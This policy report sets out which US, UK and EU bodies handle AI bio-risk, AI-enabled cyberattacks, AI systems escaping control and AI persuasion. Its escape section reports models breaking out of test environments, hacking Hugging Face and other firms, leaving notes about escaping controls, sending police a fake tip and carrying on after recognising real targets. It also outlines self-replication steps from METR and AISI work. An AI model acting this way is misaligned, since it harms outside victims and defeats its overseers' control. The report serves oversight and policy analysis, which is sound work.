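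More recently, Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and colleagues have recommended limiting access to the most dangerous training data, much as high-security laboratories limit access to the worst pathogens. Allison Berke of RAND told Pappas that it is unclear whether a model needs data on a particular virus to recreate it, or could do so from more general data. If general data is enough, restricting a few datasets would achieve much less, and regulators would have to look at the finished tool.

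Under the July policy, OSTP is to convene a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The group could notice a dangerous tool before anyone else in government, but its monitoring role doesn't give it the power to make a developer withhold the tool. US lawmakers seem to Berke to be waiting for a "shocking demonstration" before they act.

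## Do too many agencies handle AI-enabled cyberattacks?

More public bodies deal with cyberattacks than with any of the other three threat models. Most of them have distinct jobs, and some of the duplication between them is useful. The more serious problem is in the US, where the administration has added new coordinating bodies while cutting the agency that Congress set up to do much of the work.

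### What the models can do

An AI model that finds flaws in software can help companies fix them or help attackers exploit them. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so they could secure their own software. Large banks were among the early users.

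The research group Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. OpenAI's results on AISI's hardest hacking test show that Anthropic is not the only company whose models have advanced hacking abilities.

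Public bodies need to respond differently to AI that exploits flaws than to AI that finds them. Faster exploitation leaves hospitals and power companies less time to install a fix. Attackers can now use AI to build an exploit within minutes of a flaw's discovery, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). In March the security firm Mandiant said that patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days. If models also find many more flaws, someone has to sort the reports, and many open-source projects rely on volunteers for that.

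### The American agencies

| Body | Main job | Whom it can give orders to |
|---|---|---|
| CISA | Protects civilian federal networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure | Civilian federal agencies |
| NSA | Protects national security systems and gathers intelligence on foreign attackers | Agencies that run national security systems |
| FBI | Investigates cybercrime | Suspects and holders of evidence, usually through a court |
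| Office of the National Cyber Director | Advises the president and coordinates policy | Nobody |
| Departments for single sectors, such as the Treasury for finance | Work with their industry on its risks | Varies by sector |
| Sector regulators | Check the security of the firms they supervise | Those firms |

If criminals used an AI model to break into a regional bank, the FBI would investigate them, CISA could help the bank restore its systems, and the NSA might recognise the methods of a foreign state. The Treasury could warn other banks, and the bank's regulator would check whether it had neglected its security. These tasks are mostly different, so the arrangement is closer to American food safety, where agencies divide the work, than to antitrust, where two agencies do much the same job.

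Responsibility is divided even within a single industry. *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) covers a House hearing at which the leaders of four banking regulators defended their work after a breach of a Treasury system.

CISA has a very broad remit, but its powers depend on the organization it is dealing with. It can order civilian federal agencies to fix a security flaw, while most hospitals and water utilities are free to ignore its advice. It also keeps a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are already using. A 2022 law requires CISA to write a rule that makes operators of critical infrastructure report serious incidents within 72 hours, but CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for finishing it.

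Section 2 of Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order that also created the classified model test, mostly kept to these divisions. It told the Defense Department to strengthen its own networks and CISA to issue binding directives for civilian ones. It asked CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better defensive tools, including the most capable AI models where appropriate. The order called for more recruits through the government's Tech Force, which had taken on only ten people by then, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

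### Gold Eagle, the Treasury's clearinghouse

The order departed from the usual division of labour by telling the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, and companies could choose whether to take part. The clearinghouse was meant to stop people from needlessly scanning the same software, check that reported flaws were real, and decide which to fix first. It opened as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late.

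The order does not explain the choice of the Treasury. One reason is that large banks already had experience with Mythos, and the Treasury knows those banks. Another may be that CISA, unlike the Treasury, was in poor shape. The Brennan Center reads the order as an attempt to fill a leadership vacuum.

Security researchers mostly dislike the choice of the Treasury. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of an AI coding security firm, told Cybersecurity Dive that Congress had given this job to CISA and that the government should restaff CISA. Katie Moussouris, an expert on how researchers disclose vulnerabilities, said that the people who find and fix flaws have built trust over decades with the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University and have working relationships with CISA. The Treasury has no such relationships. In the White House (2026) launch announcement, Treasury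 Secretary Scott Bessent's statement was about protecting financial institutions, which is a reasonable priority for a Treasury secretary but has little relevance to a water utility.

The Treasury depends on others to run the clearinghouse. Gold Eagle is housed in the Treasury, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, but reports come in through VINCE, a platform Carnegie Mellon operates. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* describes the platform as CISA's and the clearinghouse as a way to help CISA sort a growning number of reports. Because experienced people are still involved, the choice of the Treasury is less damaging than the critics feared, but dividing the work this way makes it harder to know who is responsible if a report sits unread.

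The White House announced at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise flaws. A month later there was little public evidence of results. The experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive expected different things from its three tasks:

- **Scanning.** Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate scans only among those who take part, and researchers elsewhere will go on scanning what they like. Moussouris thought that coordinating the government's own scans was more realistic.
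- **Validation.** Companies have become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense, so this need may already be out of date.
- **Patching.** The government knows which industries foreign states and criminal gangs are targeting. It can use this to tell developers what to fix first, and to help operators who cannot easily patch old industrial equipment.

The last task seems the most valuable, but it needs people. Moussouris said that CERT/CC lacked the funding for enough analysts and reports could wait weeks or months. The White House had announced that Gold Eagle would use existing authorities and resources, so it had no obvious source of new staff.

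Collecting reports of unpatched flaws in one place also creates a target for hackers. *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* (Otto, 2026) reported that FinCEN, the Treasury's financial intelligence unit, took systems offline in November 2026 after an intrusion. This is weak evidence against the clearinghouse, because its reports go through a different system, VINCE, and because hackers get into many well-run organisations. But a hacker who got into VINCE could find flaws in the software of many companies at once.

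### CISA's losses

CISA had about 3,732 funded positions in May 2025, when the administration proposed cutting them to 2,649 (Federal News Network, *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions*, 2025). By August 2026, nearly 1,000 employees, almost a third of the workforce, had been fired or had quit since President Trump took office (Greig, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*, 2026). Most of those who left were senior career officials, whose knowledge is hard to replace quickly, according to *Warner Raises Alarm on CISA Workforce and Budget Cuts* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026).

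The agency also lost its red team, which tests defences by attacking them. In early 2025 the administration fired many people who worked on incident response, monitoring and election security. It reinstated some under a court order, then put them on paid leave, according to The Next Web's *Trump's FY27 budget would cut $700M from CISA and kill election security* (2026).

For 2027 the administration proposed cutting as many as 766 more full-time employees. The size of the proposed budget cut is unclear because the government's summary gives $707 million while its appendix shows about $360 million, as ASIS International's *2027 federal budget proposal* points out.

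CISA has been without a Senate-confirmed director for almost two years. Nick Andersen has been acting director since February 2026. The president's latest nominee, Michael LoSapio of the software company Palantir, promised senators an analysis of the gaps left by the cuts (Matishak, 2026, *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses*). At the same hearing, he refused to say who won the 2020 presidential election and denied that anyone had attacked the Capitol in January 2021. A Republican and a Democratic senator have each since said they would place a hold on his nomination.

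The administration presents the cuts as a return to CISA's core mission. SiliconANGLE's *White House targets Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency with $707M budget cut* (2026) reports that the proposal targets work on election security, misinformation and external engagement. One can fairly argue that an agency protecting power grids should stay away from disputes about what people post online. Under President Biden, CISA said that it had ended its misinformation programmes and had never had any censorship programmes.

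The stated reason explains only part of what happened. Red teams and incident responders are clearly part of the core mission. External engagement arguably is too, because CISA cannot give most infrastructure operators orders and has to persuade them. Another motive is personal, according to *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026). A source familiar with the president's thinking told Axios that Trump associates CISA with its former director, who called the 2020 election the most secure ever held.

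CISA can still legally order civilian federal agencies to fix flaws in their networks, but it now has fewer people to work out which flaws matter and help with the repairs. House Democrats asked Congress's audit office in August to study how much this has hurt CISA's performance, because so little was known, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Walkinshaw (2026). The agency has planned to hire about 300 people, and it still publishes advice. On 3 December it called for faster containment of intrusions involving AI agents (Eddy, 2026, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*).

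### The UK's single centre and the EU's network

The UK puts most of its technical expertise in one body, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, so the people who defend British networks work alongside those who spy on foreign hackers. It advises the public and private sectors and helps victims of serious attacks. In the year to August 2025 it dealt with 204 incidents it classed as nationally significant, up from 89 the year before.

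The NCSC cannot fine a company or order it to improve its security. Twelve sector regulators can do both under regulations from 2018, and the National Crime Agency and the police pursue criminals. A British hospital therefore deals with several bodies too, but they can all turn to the NCSC's technical experts. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced, would require organisations to send a first report of an incident within 24 hours and a fuller one within 72, to their regulator and the NCSC at the same time. Relying on a single centre leaves the UK with no obvious substitute if the NCSC is overwhelmed or a future government cuts it as heavily as the US has cut CISA.

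In the EU, two laws set the main duties, but member states do most of the work of handling cyberattacks. Each has at least one computer security incident response team, which receives reports and helps victims. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gives advice, supports these teams and helps them share information, but it cannot give orders to companies.

| | NIS2 Directive | Cyber Resilience Act |
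|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Mainly medium and large organisations in 18 sectors, such as energy, transport and health | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU |
| What they must report | Significant incidents | Flaws in their products that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents affecting product security |
| First report | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Who receives it | The national response team or another national authority | A national response team and ENISA, through one platform |

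Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required software makers to tell European authorities about flaws that attackers are using. Most of its other duties apply from December 2027. Reporting to Gold Eagle is voluntary, but Gold Eagle can also receive reports of flaws that nobody has exploited yet. When AI can produce an exploit within minutes, a report made only after attackers have started using a flaw may come too late for some victims.

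NIS2 is a directive, so each member state has to pass its own law to implement it. The deadline was October 2024, and in May 2025 the Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 states that they had not fully implemented it. A company operating in several countries may have to follow somewhat different national rules.

The EU laws can require several reports about one event. If attackers use a commercial AI model to exploit a flaw in hospital software and steal patient records, the software maker reports under the Cyber Resilience Act and the hospital under NIS2. The hospital also has 72 hours to tell the data protection authority. If the attack seriously harms patients, the AI developer may have to report to the AI Office. The separate reports are useful because each recipient needs somewhat different facts, but the hospital has to write its reports while its staff are trying to restore its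 systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a single entry point, run by ENISA, through which an organisation could meet several of these duties at once.

The AI Office is the only one of these EU bodies that can make a developer restrict a model. National response teams will often be the first to see how attackers are using a model, so they need a quick way to tell the AI Office.

### Backup, delay and conflicting demands

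The best recent example of useful overlap is between the American and European catalogues of software flaws. The CVE Program gives each publicly known flaw a standard number, so that defenders everywhere know they are discussing the same one. The non-profit MITRE runs it with money from CISA. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract was about to run out, and CISA extended it at the last moment. A month later ENISA opened a European vulnerability database, which it had been building under NIS2. The European database uses CVE records, so it could not fully replace the CVE Program, but it would have given defenders a starting point if CISA's funding had stopped.

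Overlap does little harm when the agencies give the same advice. In May 2026, six agencies from five countries, including CISA, the NSA and the NCSC, published joint guidance on adopting AI agents (CISA, 2026). The guidance advises organisations not to give AI agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. Six separate documents would have taken more work to write and might have contradicted each other.

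Gold Eagle shows how overlap can create conflicting demands. Suppose a bank uses an AI model to search its systems and finds a serious flaw. The Treasury would like the bank to report it. But a cybersecurity lawyer warned in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) that reporting could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. The bank may then be safest fixing the flaw quietly, which leaves other banks that use the same software vulnerable. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies needed clearer legal protection when they report voluntarily.

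The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides some protection, but Congress has kept it in force through short extensions. When Gold Eagle opened, the current extension ran only to 30 September 2026, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The UK has dealt with one version of this problem through an agreement in which the NCSC promises not to pass what a victim tells it to the data protection regulator without first seeking the victim's consent.

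Federal agencies also worked against each other in June. Ten days after the executive order gave CISA the task of helping infrastructure operators get capable models, the Commerce Department's export-control order cut off all of those operators' access to Mythos 5. Some waited two weeks to get it back. Both aims were defensible, but nobody had reconciled them in advance.

Delays are most likely in reporting flaws. Besides Gold Eagle, there are coordination projects from IBM and Red Hat (Lightwell), the Linux Foundation (Akrites) and the security firm Chainguard (Athena). *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) reports state initiatives as well. Stamos argues that the government should stay out because private efforts are succeeding. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, expects the projects to cooperate and to agree on whom to tell in what order. Until they do, a volunteer who maintains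 software might receive reports of the same flaw from several projects and spend time working out that they are duplicates.

The National Cyber Director is largely responsible for resolving such conflicts, but Sean Cairncross left the post in November, and Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, is now acting director. *Scoop* (Isenstadt and Curi, 2026) describes an amicable departure, timed to let the Senate confirm a successor before Democrats take control in January. *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership* (Matishak, 2026) cites reports that the White House aide Stephen Miller had pushed for the departure, arguing that Cairncross lacked the credentials.

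In October the president had also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. CISA had no visible part in it, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). The task force's job sounds much like what CISA and the National Cyber Director already do. A well-connected task force might settle disputes faster than a weakened agency, but it will struggle to do so without CISA, which has to carry out many of its decisions.

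Merging all these bodies would be a poor solution, because the FBI and a bank regulator need different skills and powers. Several organisations can also look for the same flaws without burdening anyone else much, but overlap becomes a problem when they give instructions. A small water utility with one computer technician needs a single answer about what to patch first, and in the US that answer could currently come from CISA, Gold Eagle or the department responsible for its sector.

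## Who acts when an AI system escapes its operator's control?

The police and the cyber agencies would probably be the first to deal with an escaped AI system, because the first visible sign is likely to be a break-in on somebody's network. But no body in the US, the UK or the EU is specifically responsible for finding such a system and shutting it down. Most of the powers that would help belong to the police and depend on a crime, which normally requires a person who meant to commit it.

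### Can a model copy itself and keep running?

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published by METR in November 2024, describes how AI models might replicate autonomously. First, a copy of a capable model leaves its developer's control because someone steals it, the developer publishes the weights, or the model copies itself out. The copy then earns or steals money, perhaps through online fraud, and rents computers to run more copies. These spread across many places, so no single shutdown removes them all. METR saw no decisive barrier to the number of copies growing very large, and thought the authorities would struggle to find copies in small, hidden clusters. It was less certain how much harm would follow.

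Better security at AI developers would make theft and self-copying harder, but it would do nothing about a replicating system that somebody builds from open weights.

*RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from AISI, divides the ability to replicate into four parts: getting resources, copying the weights out, starting up on new computers, and staying there. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. The models could rent servers, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up lasting copies. In December 2025 AISI put the best models' success rate on its replication tests at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023.

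Those results predate the models of 2026, and newer evidence from real incidents is mixed. The OpenAI models that broke into another company in July kept going for days and used other people's accounts to relay traffic and store data, according to OpenAI (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a model that tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed each time, which fits the weakness AISI had found. Claude did not copy itself out in any of the three incidents.

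Models can now probably perform most of the individual steps. It is still uncertain whether one could perform all of them in a row and then survive attempts to remove it. A frontier model's size is also an obstacle, because its weights take up a lot of storage and need several expensive chips to run. A smaller open model would be easier to hide but less capable.

### The incidents of 2026

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, could hack. They were looking for the answers to the test, and they took them from Hugging Face's production database. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports more than 17,600 hacking actions.

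Hugging Face caught and stopped the intrusion itself. On 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not yet know who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI's security team also noticed the activity, but perhaps only after a week. That figure comes from a Reuters report cited in a letter from two members of Congress (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). Weeks before the breach, OpenAI had missed warning signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026).

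In response to the news, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful software that a model had published ran on 15 outside computers, including one owned by a security company.

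| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When it happened | July 2026 | From April 2026 |
| Who suffered the breach | Hugging Face, and account holders on four other services | Three organisations |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, and OpenAI's security team | Anthropic, in a review that began on 23 July |
| Whom the developer told | Hugging Face, the other services, the maker of a flawed software product | Its testing partner and the affected organisations, from 27 July |
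| Public disclosure | 21 July | 30 July |
| Government bodies named among those told | None | None |

Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and it had not yet managed to reach the third when it published. If Anthropic had not gone looking, the victims might never have found out.

Anthropic considers its cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A misunderstanding with its testing partner had left the models connected to the internet, although their instructions said they were not. That seems a fair account of most of the runs, in which the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise. The explanation is less reassuring in the most serious case, where the model recognised that its target was real and carried on. When Anthropic later tested newer models in a simulation of one incident, they acted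 harmfully less often but still "at concerning rates", and each time they had first stated that their surroundings were simulated.

CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* then covered a fourth incident at Anthropic in September, and Google and Meta also reported breaches. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that many researchers at the companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer. That is a guess, but it is hard to dismiss because Anthropic went three months without noticing an escape. Government testers have the problem too. Al Jazeera's *How are companies, governments responding to the OpenAI hack?* reports AISI's disclosure in July that a model it was investigating had tried to hack its test systems, without doing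 any damage.

### Who responded

In these public accounts, a victim made the only report to the authorities, though the developers may have told officials privately. The FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026). OpenAI itself decided to deactivate its prototype and cut off researchers' access to it, and Anthropic itself decided to pause training in late July, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Neither company has described these steps as a response to an order.

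The visible public response came mostly from legislators and state attorneys general, who asked questions afterwards. On 31 July the Republican chairman of a House cyber security subcommittee and its senior Democrat asked OpenAI for a briefing. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records, including notes that an agent had left itself about escaping its controls (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and called decisions by OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

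Two states went further and issued subpoenas. Alabama's attorney general wants to know whether OpenAI's safety controls broke the state's consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company a year earlier, served its subpoena by early November (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

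So public bodies could demand information, but only weeks or months later and under laws written for other purposes. Alabama's legal route does not quite fit, because the main victim was a company that OpenAI's models attacked, not a consumer who bought something from OpenAI. California's incident law might not have required a report, since nobody was hurt.

### The October 2026 guidance

In October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which Johnson calls the US government's most detailed guidance on securing AI test environments. The guidance gives officials and companies a shared term for what happened in July.

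An AI control incident, which the administration calls an "SI control incident", occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, and they may define the agent's task or keep people in charge of the agent. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. An incident can happen in development, testing or use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

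The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or some information is the target. One event can be both, but either can happen without the other.

| Event | AI control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals break into a developer's network and steal a model | No | Yes |
| An attacker's hidden instructions make an agent leak data | No | Yes |
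| An agent breaks into another company without instruction | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes a payment that nobody authorised | Yes | Not necessarily |

Most existing reporting duties fall on the target of an incident. The long-delayed US rule on infrastructure would require a power company to report what happened to its own systems, but would not require an AI developer to report what its agent had done to someone else's. Key details of the rule were still uncertain in late September, according to Poireault (2026), in *US*.

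The agencies' definition is also broader than some earlier ones. In 2025, RAND defined loss of control as a failure of oversight "leading to unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". The agencies don't require such consequences, so their term also covers small incidents that a company could learn from before a large one happens.

But the word "uninstructed" leaves a gap. If somebody downloads an open model, tells it to copy itself as widely as possible, and walks away, the model is following instructions. This is therefore not a control incident, although whoever has to shut the copies down faces much the same problem.

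Anthropic's cases are borderline because the company had told its models to attack something. They probably still count as control incidents, since nobody had told the models to attack real companies and a fictional exercise implies that they shouldn't.

The last of the five stages in the agencies' guidance is reporting, which involves coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. All ten practices are voluntary, so the guidance does not require companies to report incidents. The guidance also leaves a common severity scale to future work, so for now each developer judges how serious its own incident was.

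On 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair the harm, and warned that delayed notification "will not be tolerated" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). The warning came after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing. The task force has no obvious legal power of its own to punish a company that reports late, but few developers would want to risk doing so after the Fable 5 episode.

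The guidance mainly addresses organisations that train or test agents, and offers less to the people those agents might harm. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that it leaves victims dangerously exposed. NIST's announcement of a workshop report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists "clarifying coordination and responsibilities" among developers, deployers and users as future work. That list omits cloud companies, whose servers an escaped system would need.

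### A copy on somebody else's servers

In July the developers could still switch their models off. The harder case is a copy that the developer wants to shut down but can't, because it runs on servers the copy has rented under a false name. It pays its bills with money it has earned or stolen, and takes instructions from nobody.

| Power | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information from the host | FBI and prosecutors, usually through a court | Police, usually through a court | National prosecutors, including across borders |
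| Set conditions for hosts | No general duty to look for escaped systems | No general duty to look for escaped systems | Security duties, but not a specific duty to look for escaped systems |
| Stop the copy | A court, if there is a link to a crime | A court, if there is a link to a crime | National courts, and cyber authorities in some cases |
| Respond | FBI and CISA | National Crime Agency and NCSC | National police and response teams |

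The quickest remedy is for the cloud company hosting the system to close the account, which it can do without involving any official. Its contract normally allows this when a customer breaks its terms, and most large providers would act within hours if a developer they trusted called them. Legal powers matter when the host is slow, doubts the warning, or does not care, as with some small hosting companies that make their money by ignoring complaints.

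American investigators can act against software on a large scale before arresting anyone. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had used court warrants to delete malware from about 4,200 computers in the US. The crime in that case was clear, because hackers working for the Chinese government had installed the malware. Judges would have much less basis for a warrant against an AI copy that rents a server with honestly earned money. CISA can advise the hosting company but can't give it orders. The developer might ask a civil court to protect its trade secrets, since the copy contains its weights, but that wouldn't help with an open model, whose weights are public.

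British police would also go through the courts and face the same question about the crime. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is not yet law, but as introduced it would let ministers direct regulated organisations, including data centres, to act when national security is at risk. A minister could then plausibly order a host to cut off a dangerous tenant without waiting for a prosecutor.

In the EU, the NIS2 Directive lets national authorities give cloud providers binding instructions to prevent or remedy a security incident. But NIS2 defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services, such as an intrusion or an outage. If an escaped AI system rents cloud servers, pays on time and doesn't interfere with other customers, its activity may not qualify.

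Since August 2026, a prosecutor in one EU country has also been able to demand data directly from a provider in another, which must respond within eight hours in an emergency. This power applies only in criminal cases, and it would help authorities find copies of the system but not shut them down. The AI Office can order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, but the developer cannot withdraw a copy it no longer controls. The Office has no comparable power over a company that only rents out the servers.

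Outside these jurisdictions, authorities have slower tools. Members of the Budapest Convention, the main treaty on cybercrime, run 24-hour contact points and help each other secure evidence, but Russia and China have not joined. Military and intelligence units such as US Cyber Command or the UK's National Cyber Force might be able to disable a server there. Their governments would first have to decide that stopping a program no state had sent justified interfering with a computer in another country. National crisis plans determine who would make that decision and on whose advice.

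### Computer crime without a criminal

The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which Stanciuc notes is hard to establish when an AI agent acts alone. An agent is not a legal person, and OpenAI's staff did not mean to break into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent". The law professor Gabriel Weil, whom Stanciuc quotes, has warned that nobody might be liable today for an agent's act, even if the same act would be a crime if a person did it.

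UK law is slightly wider, because recklessness can be enough for the offence of impairing a computer under the Computer Misuse Act. The accused must still have known that the act was unauthorised. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish intentional attacks. It also makes a company liable when poor supervision lets someone under its authority commit an attack for its benefit, but the attacker must again be a person. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* mentions potential criminal liability under computer misuse laws, so it remains unsettled whether a company could be prosecuted. A prosecutor would have a better case against a company that knew its agents were breaking out and deliberately let them continue than against one that was merely careless.

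This difficulty affects investigations more later on than at the start. Hugging Face could go to law enforcement in July because it appeared to be the victim of an ordinary, if unusually automated, attack. Police can investigate a suspected crime without knowing who committed it or whether anyone did. But once they establish that no person was behind it, the basis for further warrants may weaken while the copy is still running.

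Data protection law avoids the problem because it does not depend on criminal intent. The Record points out that British and European rules would typically require organisations to notify regulators of a breach like the most serious one at Anthropic. But the deadline runs from when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, so a victim that has not noticed the breach has not missed the deadline. The rules also cover only personal data.

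### Ordinary cybersecurity plus liability?

One reasonable view is that governments do not need a new institution to deal with AI systems that escape their operators' control. On this view, companies should secure their test environments as they secure their other systems, cyber agencies should help the victims, and courts should make developers pay for the damage. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law works better than new rules. Bessent told Congress in September that making creators liable was the best way to guarantee safety.

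The July incidents give this view some support. Hugging Face's defenders stopped the intrusion before they knew that it came from an experiment at OpenAI, and they would have needed much the same skills against a human attacker. Developers are also better able than any official to prevent an escape, so it makes sense for them to bear the cost. Liability can also help prevent escapes if companies take more care because they expect to be sued.

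But the law it relies on is unsettled. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds essential gaps in liability for what agents do, especially for model developers. It is unclear whether the company that built a model or the business that used it should pay. Two proposals in Congress would settle parts of this. A bill from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which would spare victims the difficult job of proving that the precautions were inadequate.

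The EU already has a form of liability without fault. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. The directive also would not cover a research prototype that its developer never put on the market.

The view is harder to apply to incidents that involve no break-in. The agencies' guidance lists examples such as unauthorised payments, unauthorised messages to outsiders, and agents that operate machinery in ways nobody approved.

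| Event without an intrusion | Who would normally deal with it | How well existing law fits |
|---|---|---|
| An agent makes an unapproved payment | The bank and its regulator | Fairly well, because there is a measurable loss |
| An agent misuses machinery | Workplace or product safety regulators | Fairly well, if they learn that an agent was involved |
| An agent sends the police a false tip | The police force that receives it | Poorly, because the offence usually requires a person who knew the tip was false |
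| A copy pays for its own servers and harms nobody yet | Nobody in particular | Very poorly |

The first two cases suggest that the sceptics are right about a lot. A bank regulator does not need to understand autonomous agents in depth to make a bank repay a customer. The false tip is a harder case, since it might waste an afternoon of police time or send armed officers to an innocent person's door, and a cyber agency would have no reason to hear about it because nobody's computer was attacked.

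Both halves of the proposal fail for the quiet copy. It has not broken into any network, so no victim will call the NCSC or CISA, and no one can sue because no one has lost anything. The copy may also come from an open model whose developer did nothing unlawful, or from a small firm that has since gone bankrupt. Yet a shutdown would be easiest at this stage, before there are more copies in more countries.

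## Who is responsible for AI-driven persuasion and manipulation?

No institution in the US, the UK or the EU is responsible for AI persuasion as a whole. Different bodies deal with foreign influence operations, domestic political persuasion and the manipulation of individual users, although the same chatbot could be used for all three. EU regulators have the most power over persuasion. The US has closed or shrunk most of the units that tracked foreign influence, partly because the administration regarded them as censors.

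| | US | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign influence operations | Intelligence agencies, FBI | Security agencies, Ofcom | National agencies, the EU's diplomatic service, the Commission |
| Domestic political persuasion | Federal Election Commission, and the communications commission for calls and texts | Electoral Commission | National authorities, the Commission |
| Manipulation of individual users | Federal Trade Commission, states | Consumer and data protection regulators, Ofcom in part | National authorities, AI Office |

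### How persuasive are chatbots?

Two large studies of political persuasion by AI appeared in December 2025. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) was published in *Science*. UK adults talked with one of 19 AI models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. The published version reports 76,977 responses from 42,357 people. Models with only a basic instruction to persuade moved people 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

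Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Extra training for persuasion had a larger effect, and made a small open model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. A regulator that watches only frontier models could therefore miss some other models that are very persuasive. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had models argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The model supporting Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, which is more than television adverts typically achieve. Opposing voters in Canada and Poland shifted by about ten points. The participants knew that the AI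 would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes, so the effect in a real campaign could be different.

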